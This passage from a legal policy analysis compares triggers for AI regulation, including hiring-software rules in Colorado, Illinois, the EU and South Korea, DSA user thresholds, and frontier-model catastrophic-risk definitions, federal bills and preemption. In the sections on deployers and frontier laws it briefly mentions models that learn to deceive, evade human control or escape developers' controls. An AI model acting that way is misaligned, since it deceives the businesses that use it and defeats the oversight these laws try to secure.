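Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. A simple example supports the objection. Suppose a recruiter and a program each independently reject 90% of applicants. The program will also have rejected 90% of the people the recruiter rejects. If the recruiter had looked at the program's output, the draft rule would presume that the program influenced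 all those shared rejections, although it influenced none of them.

The presumption still has a good practical justification. Without it, an applicant would have to prove what went on in the recruiter's mind without having the employer's records. The draft also lets the employer rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Reasons the recruiter wrote down before looking at the score would be good evidence of this.

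The Chamber also wants to exempt programs that apply fixed rules written by people, such as rejecting anyone with less than five years' experience. Such a program can still rely on a wrong date in someone's work history. The right to correct her record would help the applicant above just as much whether a simple cutoff or a neural network screened her. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked the state to strengthen the draft rules instead.

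### Illinois, Europe and South Korea

Since January 1, 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The amendments also bar employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups and require them to give notice that they use AI for these decisions.

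Comparing selection rates between groups avoids having to decide how much the software influenced a particular rejection, but it makes the problem harder for one person to see. If software selects 10% of men and 6% of women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. A rejected woman can't learn this from her own result, so she or the state needs data on everyone who applied.

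The ban on discriminatory effects may not need a definition of AI. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to diploma requirements and written tests, and courts can apply it to any selection method. The notice requirement needs a definition because employers have to know which tools to disclose.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. An applicant in Europe would therefore have a strong argument that software scoring her application was covered.

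Article 27 requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them.

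These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including Article 27, until December 2, 2027. The delay did not directly cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them was also postponed, so a person who asked for an explanation before December 2027 would have an uncertain claim.

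South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, separates users from "affected persons", people whose lives, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. With hiring software, the employer is the user and the applicant, who has more to lose, is the affected person. Many laws about "consumers" or "users" don't make this distinction.

One of the Act's general principles is that affected persons should be able to receive a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. But the Act's specific duties fall mainly on companies that develop AI or provide AI products and services, and the required notices go to users. Korean civil society groups have complained that an employer using someone else's hiring software counts only as a user and so avoids those duties. A job applicant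 rejected this way is an affected person under the Act but can demand little from the employer.

### The burden on deployers

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to relying on rules about how AI is used, because a handful of companies build frontier models while an enormous number use them. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect access to jobs or services.

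Under HB 1709, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. It might even have needed one for using a language model to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such requirements to discourage companies from adopting AI and to centralize decisions about it among senior managers, even though useful applications often come from people experimenting throughout a company.

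They also argue that rules on how AI is used come too late for some of the most serious risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, an employer that buys access to it will probably not be able to detect this and may even be one of the victims.

Much of the first objection does not apply to Colorado's replacement law. The law requires no impact assessments, and it excludes advertising and tools that an individual uses solely to draft text, so it should not cover either of the Texas examples. Texas dropped HB 1709 and enacted a narrower law. These changes suggest that the worst problems came from combining broad definitions of a decision with heavy duties, and that legislators can fix them without abandoning affected-party triggers.

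Better drafting can't answer the second objection. Maldonado's stronger answer is that the two kinds of law have different purposes. Frontier laws deal with exceptional dangers from the most capable models, while laws like those in Colorado, Illinois and California deal with harms from how people use AI. For example, an applicant can be rejected because of a bad spreadsheet formula that no frontier law would cover, and explaining the rejection to her wouldn't stop someone from stealing a dangerous model.

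Even Colorado's lighter duties place some burden on companies. The draft rules would require companies to identify sources of personal data by name, including data brokers, schools and employers. The Chamber says this may be impossible for companies with many suppliers, and complains that the state has published no cost estimate. When businesses asked earlier for more time to comply, the state said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. The Chamber objects that this doesn't bind officials later, and wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes the final rules.

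The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covered only tools that substantially assisted or replaced human judgment, and employers decided for themselves whether theirs did. Outsiders couldn't distinguish an employer with no covered tool from one that ignored the law.

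Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement of Colorado's law could also be weak, because only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the state would need 0.4 additional employees.

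### Counting users

A legislature can spare small companies by regulating only services that reach many people. California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users or visitors. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission can adjust this threshold if the population changes substantially.

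Companies must publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission then decides which services to designate. A designated company has four months to start meeting the extra duties. It must assess and reduce risks such as harm to children, mental health and elections. It must also pay for an independent audit each year and give researchers access to data.

OpenAI reported about 41 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months ending in March 2025, just below the threshold. For the next six months it reported about 120 million. A service can therefore go from below the threshold to nearly three times the threshold between two reports, and still have no extra duties until four months after the Commission designates it.

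Counting ChatGPT's users was also easier than classifying the service. The Act's stricter duties apply only to online platforms and search engines, and it was written mainly for services that carry or find other people's content, whereas ChatGPT writes most of its own answers. Its search feature looks more like a search engine, so the published user figure covered only that feature. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether and how the Act's top tier applied to ChatGPT. The search feature may determine whether this part of the Act applies, even though a teenager who asks ChatGPT about self-harm faces much the same risk whether or not the model searches the web.

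Companies can even dispute which users should count. The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued for counting only about 30 million, because the rest hadn't seen products from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this in 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen such products, so the Commission could count them all. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep better records, which might let them report smaller numbers.

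User numbers also matter under Annex XIII of the AI Act, described earlier, although it sets a figure only for business users, not end users. Criteria based on user numbers suit risks that grow with a model's popularity, such as many businesses failing at once because they rely on the same model. They work less well for open-weight models because people can download and run them without registering with the developer.

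User counts are also a poor measure of harm to people who never use the model. An assistant with 50 million users may mostly help them write emails, while a stolen model with three users could help them plan an attack on a city. A rule triggered by a high user count would cover only the assistant.

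## Mass harm and laws that combine triggers

The frontier laws mainly address events that could kill or injure people who have never used the model. They define these events by the number of victims and the cost of the damage, but which developers they cover depends on the number of operations used in training. The laws use different measures because a developer needs to know its duties before it starts training, and nobody can count the victims of an attack before it happens.

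### How the laws define a catastrophe

The three state laws require developers to deal with "catastrophic risk", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists.

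| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | How the model must contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by the model, or comparable grave harm |
| RAISE Act before amendment | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or serious crimes by the model without meaningful human intervention |
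| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading human control |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Help "not publicly available" with one of those weapons or a cyber weapon; otherwise the same as the state laws |

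The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up one person at a time. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot caused about 100 suicides a year among a million heavy users. That is twice the death threshold in the state definitions, but each death would be a separate incident, and none would involve a listed weapon, crime or loss of control.

The kinds of model contribution a definition lists matter as much as its numerical thresholds. Suppose a hacker uses a model to write code for an attack on a hospital network, directs every step himself, and 60 patients die. The state definitions probably don't cover this risk, because they cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act's definition would cover it if the model's help was not publicly available.

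The federal wording is also weaker on help that is available elsewhere. The Illinois definition excludes information that is publicly accessible from other sources, unless the only other source is a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. The U.S. House of Representatives version keeps this rule but also requires the help itself to be "not publicly available", with no exception for help from other models. Under that version, a developer could argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk once someone has published a model that gives similar help.

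The compute threshold also limits which harms count, because only a frontier model can create a "catastrophic risk" under these definitions. If a model trained on 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, helped terrorists kill 200 people, the attack would not qualify. Yet SB 53's findings warn that smaller companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeats that warning.

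European law sets a much lower threshold for harm. The serious incidents CSIS lists include the death of one person, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

A law can also require reports before anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception by the model that shows increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the Illinois law require death or bodily injury for the first two. The attack on Hugging Face, which California said it could not treat as reportable, would probably qualify as a loss of control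 under the federal bill if the models involved were frontier models.

### When the victim count becomes a trigger

In the state laws, the 50-victim threshold mostly determines what a developer must assess and write about. In two federal proposals, it would also help determine when the government could stop a model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if only its developer used it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Unless the order exempted them, it would also apply to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. It could therefore cover a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but only if the developer, an affiliate or someone working with them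 had made it.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, uses the same numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the judgment of the department or the outside evaluators.

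Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the numbers by saying they came directly from California law, but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his response in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and agrees that the thresholds are too high.

The origin of the numbers is a poor reason to use them in Anthropic's draft. If a model seems likely to help someone kill 40 people, SB 53 only lets the developer leave that risk out of its framework. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would be unable to use the bill's procedure to block the model. Cimino notes that the government would keep its other powers, including export controls, but the draft was supposed to be a more orderly alternative to them.

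### Shavell's four factors

A legislature could instead leave developers alone until someone is hurt and then make them pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach with safety rules that apply in advance and identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for all the harm, whether the injurer will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

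The second factor is the most important for mass harm. A developer that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if it costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid. That expected saving is

q × Δp × min(H, W)

where q is the chance that victims sue successfully, Δp is how much the safeguard reduces the probability of the disaster, H is the harm, and W is the most the developer can pay. Suppose a $200 million safeguard reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $1 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But a developer that can pay at most $50 billion saves only 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million, even if victims are certain to win. If they have only an even chance of winning, it saves $25 million.

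In a later survey of accident liability, Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can reduce it, but only up to the amount that insurers will cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and share larger losses, but it also caps their total liability. The government licenses each plant before it operates, rather than relying on liability alone for nuclear safety.

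The chance of a successful lawsuit may also be low. After an engineered outbreak, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, or whether it gave him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no chat logs.

The other two factors are more favorable to liability. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, so detailed technical rules may require the wrong precautions. But developers have less of a knowledge advantage when a danger has never caused harm, because they learn about it only by testing, and liability gives them too little reason to test. The laws' focus on disclosure and outside review therefore makes sense, since it gets information from developers without requiring officials to design safeguards.

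Liability also costs little to run when accidents are rare, whereas firms have to comply with safety rules every year. A narrow technical trigger keeps that cost down by covering fewer firms. A regulator can afford to supervise ten frontier developers, but not every firm whose software might contribute to a disaster.

For smaller harms, lawsuits can give a large developer a strong reason to be careful, because it can easily pay damages for a death that its chatbot caused. An employer can also afford to compensate a wrongly rejected job applicant, but she may never learn that software misjudged her, so q is close to zero. Notices like those in Colorado's law help by making lawsuits and complaints more likely.

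Shavell concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained in important ways. That supports rules that apply before mass harm occurs, but it doesn't show that compute should trigger them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he finds that it is generally best to use regulation and liability together, because regulators lack knowledge and liability weakens when injurers avoid being sued or can't pay.

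### Duties to people who have not been hurt yet

A trigger based on victims seems to come too late for a catastrophe. Everyone on earth is a potential victim, so it doesn't narrow down which products to regulate. The first disaster might cost more than the developer owns. And a new kind of model has no record of injuries from which regulators could tell that it is dangerous.

But a law can protect foreseeable victims before anyone is injured. Buick owed MacPherson a duty to inspect the wheel before it sold the car, although he could enforce that duty only after the crash. Legislatures can allow earlier enforcement. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty depends on the presence of workers rather than on any particular machine, and inspectors can cite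 an employer before an accident. If the danger is imminent, the Labor Department can ask a federal court to stop the work.

Cimino compares Anthropic's draft with this kind of emergency power. Mowshowitz objects that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He also notes that the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

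Congress could write a similar general duty for AI, barring anyone from releasing or using a system if they knew, or should have known, that it made a mass-casualty attack much easier. This duty would cover a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, its developer's revenue or how it was released. It would also be broad enough to still apply when training methods change.

The main difficulty is that inspectors can cite an employer under the general duty only if they show that the employer or its industry "recognized" the hazard. AI developers could more easily say that nobody had recognized a new danger, especially if they hadn't looked for it. "Should have known" is a better standard, but a court would have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and experts may disagree.

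Officials also can't use a general duty to decide whom to inspect. The workplace safety agency is responsible for millions of workplaces and can visit only a small fraction of them each year. An AI regulator would also need to choose whom to watch, and could reasonably do so using compute, spending or test results. So a law can use a technical trigger to select the developers that must report and accept audits, while applying a duty to foreseeable victims to everyone. If the trigger missed a dangerous model, its developer would still have a duty to take care.

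### Four systems under each trigger

Consider four systems that differ in who could be hurt and how.

- A developer that spends $3 billion a year on advanced AI trains a highly capable general-purpose model on 8 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it. The developer has never trained a larger one.
- Another developer, with similar spending and revenue above $500 million, trains a model on 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research.
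- A startup runs a companion app on a small open-weight model, and many of its users are 13.
- An employer builds its own program to screen job applicants. It multiplies 12 facts about each person by weights learned from past hiring decisions, then adds up the results.

| Trigger | Capable 8 × 10^25 model | Internal 3 × 10^26 model | Companion app | Screening program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 (state frontier laws) | No | Yes | No | No |
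| Compute above 10^25 (EU) | Yes | Above the threshold, but perhaps exempt | No | No |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, if testers can draw them out | Yes, if testers get access | No | No |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Release to outsiders | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Child user (SB 243) | Probably, if the operator knows | No | Yes, if the operator knows | No |
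| Person judged by the system (Colorado) | Only if someone uses it for such decisions | Only if the developer does | No | Probably |
| Injury to a person (liability and discrimination law) | After harm | After harm | After harm | After a rejection |

Only the rule in the last row covers all four systems, and it applies only after something has gone wrong. The state compute threshold covers the large internal model but not the large model that outsiders can use, while a rule based on release does the opposite.

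COPPA covers only children under 13, so federal law doesn't require the startup to get parental consent for the companion app's 13-year-old users. SB 243 gives those users extra protections, but only if the startup knows they are minors.

A system can affect someone's life with very little computing. The screening program might need under a billion operations to learn its 12 weights from 100,000 past applications, about 10^17 times less than the American frontier threshold. Colorado's exclusion for spreadsheets probably wouldn't apply to the program, because it learned its weights from data. Europe's rules on hiring software might not cover it either, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines leave some basic statistical systems outside the definition of AI. Discrimination law would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how an employer selects people.

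### Requiring both conditions or either one

Legislators can also combine triggers within one law, and whether they join the conditions with "and" or "or" can matter more than the numbers they choose. Suppose a compute test catches 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, while a spending test catches 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If the tests make independent mistakes, the combinations give these results:

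| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |
| Either test | 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 94% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% |

Real tests overlap more than this because companies that spend heavily also tend to train large models, so the difference would be smaller but in the same direction. Requiring both conditions suits expensive duties such as licensing, where covering a harmless model does real damage, while accepting either suits a short report or a first round of testing.

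The American laws mostly apply their main duties only to developers that meet several tests at once. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from a developer that meets both its compute and revenue tests, and the FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft required a minimum revenue even for the basic category of frontier developer. That draft would not have covered a well-funded lab with no sales. In the EU, a model can come under the strictest rules through either compute or individual designation.

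### Which state laws Congress might displace

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law. Three proposals from 2026 would preempt some state AI laws, but each describes those laws differently.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | State rules it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June discussion draft) | For three years, laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after deployment |
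| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | New developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and state procurement rules |
| Anthropic draft (October leak) | Frontier AI laws, and state action to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Child safety, whistleblower protection and common-law liability |

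Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's law requiring summaries of training data and part of its watermark law, and would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive.

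In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks courts would read the draft more broadly. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, so courts might look at a state law's practical effect rather than its label. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, but California had banned slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and from selling their meat. The Supreme Court held that even the sales ban could not apply to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because in effect it regulated how they operated.

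On that reading, Bullock expects the draft to displace Colorado's law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules on the same subject, and a Texas law that bans developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about chatbot laws like Idaho's, which regulate operators but might require changes in training. Whether the draft displaces those laws could depend on the specific duty, because a company can add a crisis hotline message after training but may have to retrain a model that encourages emotional dependence.

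The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced the next month, is much narrower. Trahan's office says its preemption clause is "aimed at" closely related laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But the bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations and does not specify what counts as new, so a state could argue that its existing law survives. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption. It was still in committee in early December and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

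Rep. Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The rules differ little now because all three states use nearly the same definitions, but from 2028 Illinois will require audits that the others don't. Bullock gives a better reason for federal law. He argues that the federal government has far more capacity than a state to license auditors and write technical rules. He would accept trading the state frontier laws for a strong federal system, but he objects to blocking a wider group of laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be clearer.

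Anthropic's draft would displace the frontier laws in much the same way, but Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would keep their common law on liability, which in Shavell's terms works worst for mass harm, but would lose a power they could use before the harm happens. A federal court could still block a model, but only if the Commerce Department asked. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the preemption language. Cimino says the company wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

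### How carve-outs favor some anchors

Because of these exceptions, whether a state rule survives can depend on whom it protects. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report every case in which their chatbot encouraged self-harm. If the law covers only users under 18, the FRONTIER Act's exception for minors would protect it. If it covers everyone, a developer could argue that it creates a new duty to report safety incidents. The state could reply that the law is ordinary consumer protection, but the exception for consumer protection doesn't apply to laws that regulate how developers train, evaluate or release models. A cautious legislature would therefore limit the law to minors, even if adults faced the same danger.

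The Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which has an exception for laws that protect minors. Bullock expects the June draft to displace the ban, because preemption under that draft depends on when the regulated conduct takes place and there is no such exception.

General consumer law would also survive the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 and the Illinois law forbid frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act might displace those provisions, but a state attorney general could still sue over the same statement under a general ban on deceiving consumers. The attorney general would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is easy for an advertisement but harder for a technical document few customers read.

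The FRONTIER Act could leave the capable model trained on 8 × 10^25 operations with less oversight than any of the other three systems. The bill's duties apply only to models trained on more than 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Its ban on state rules about incident reporting refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model, so a state probably couldn't require this developer to report a loss of control. A state would have a better argument for requiring a safety framework or an audit, because the bill displaces those rules only where they concern "catastrophic risk", which it defines as coming only from frontier models.
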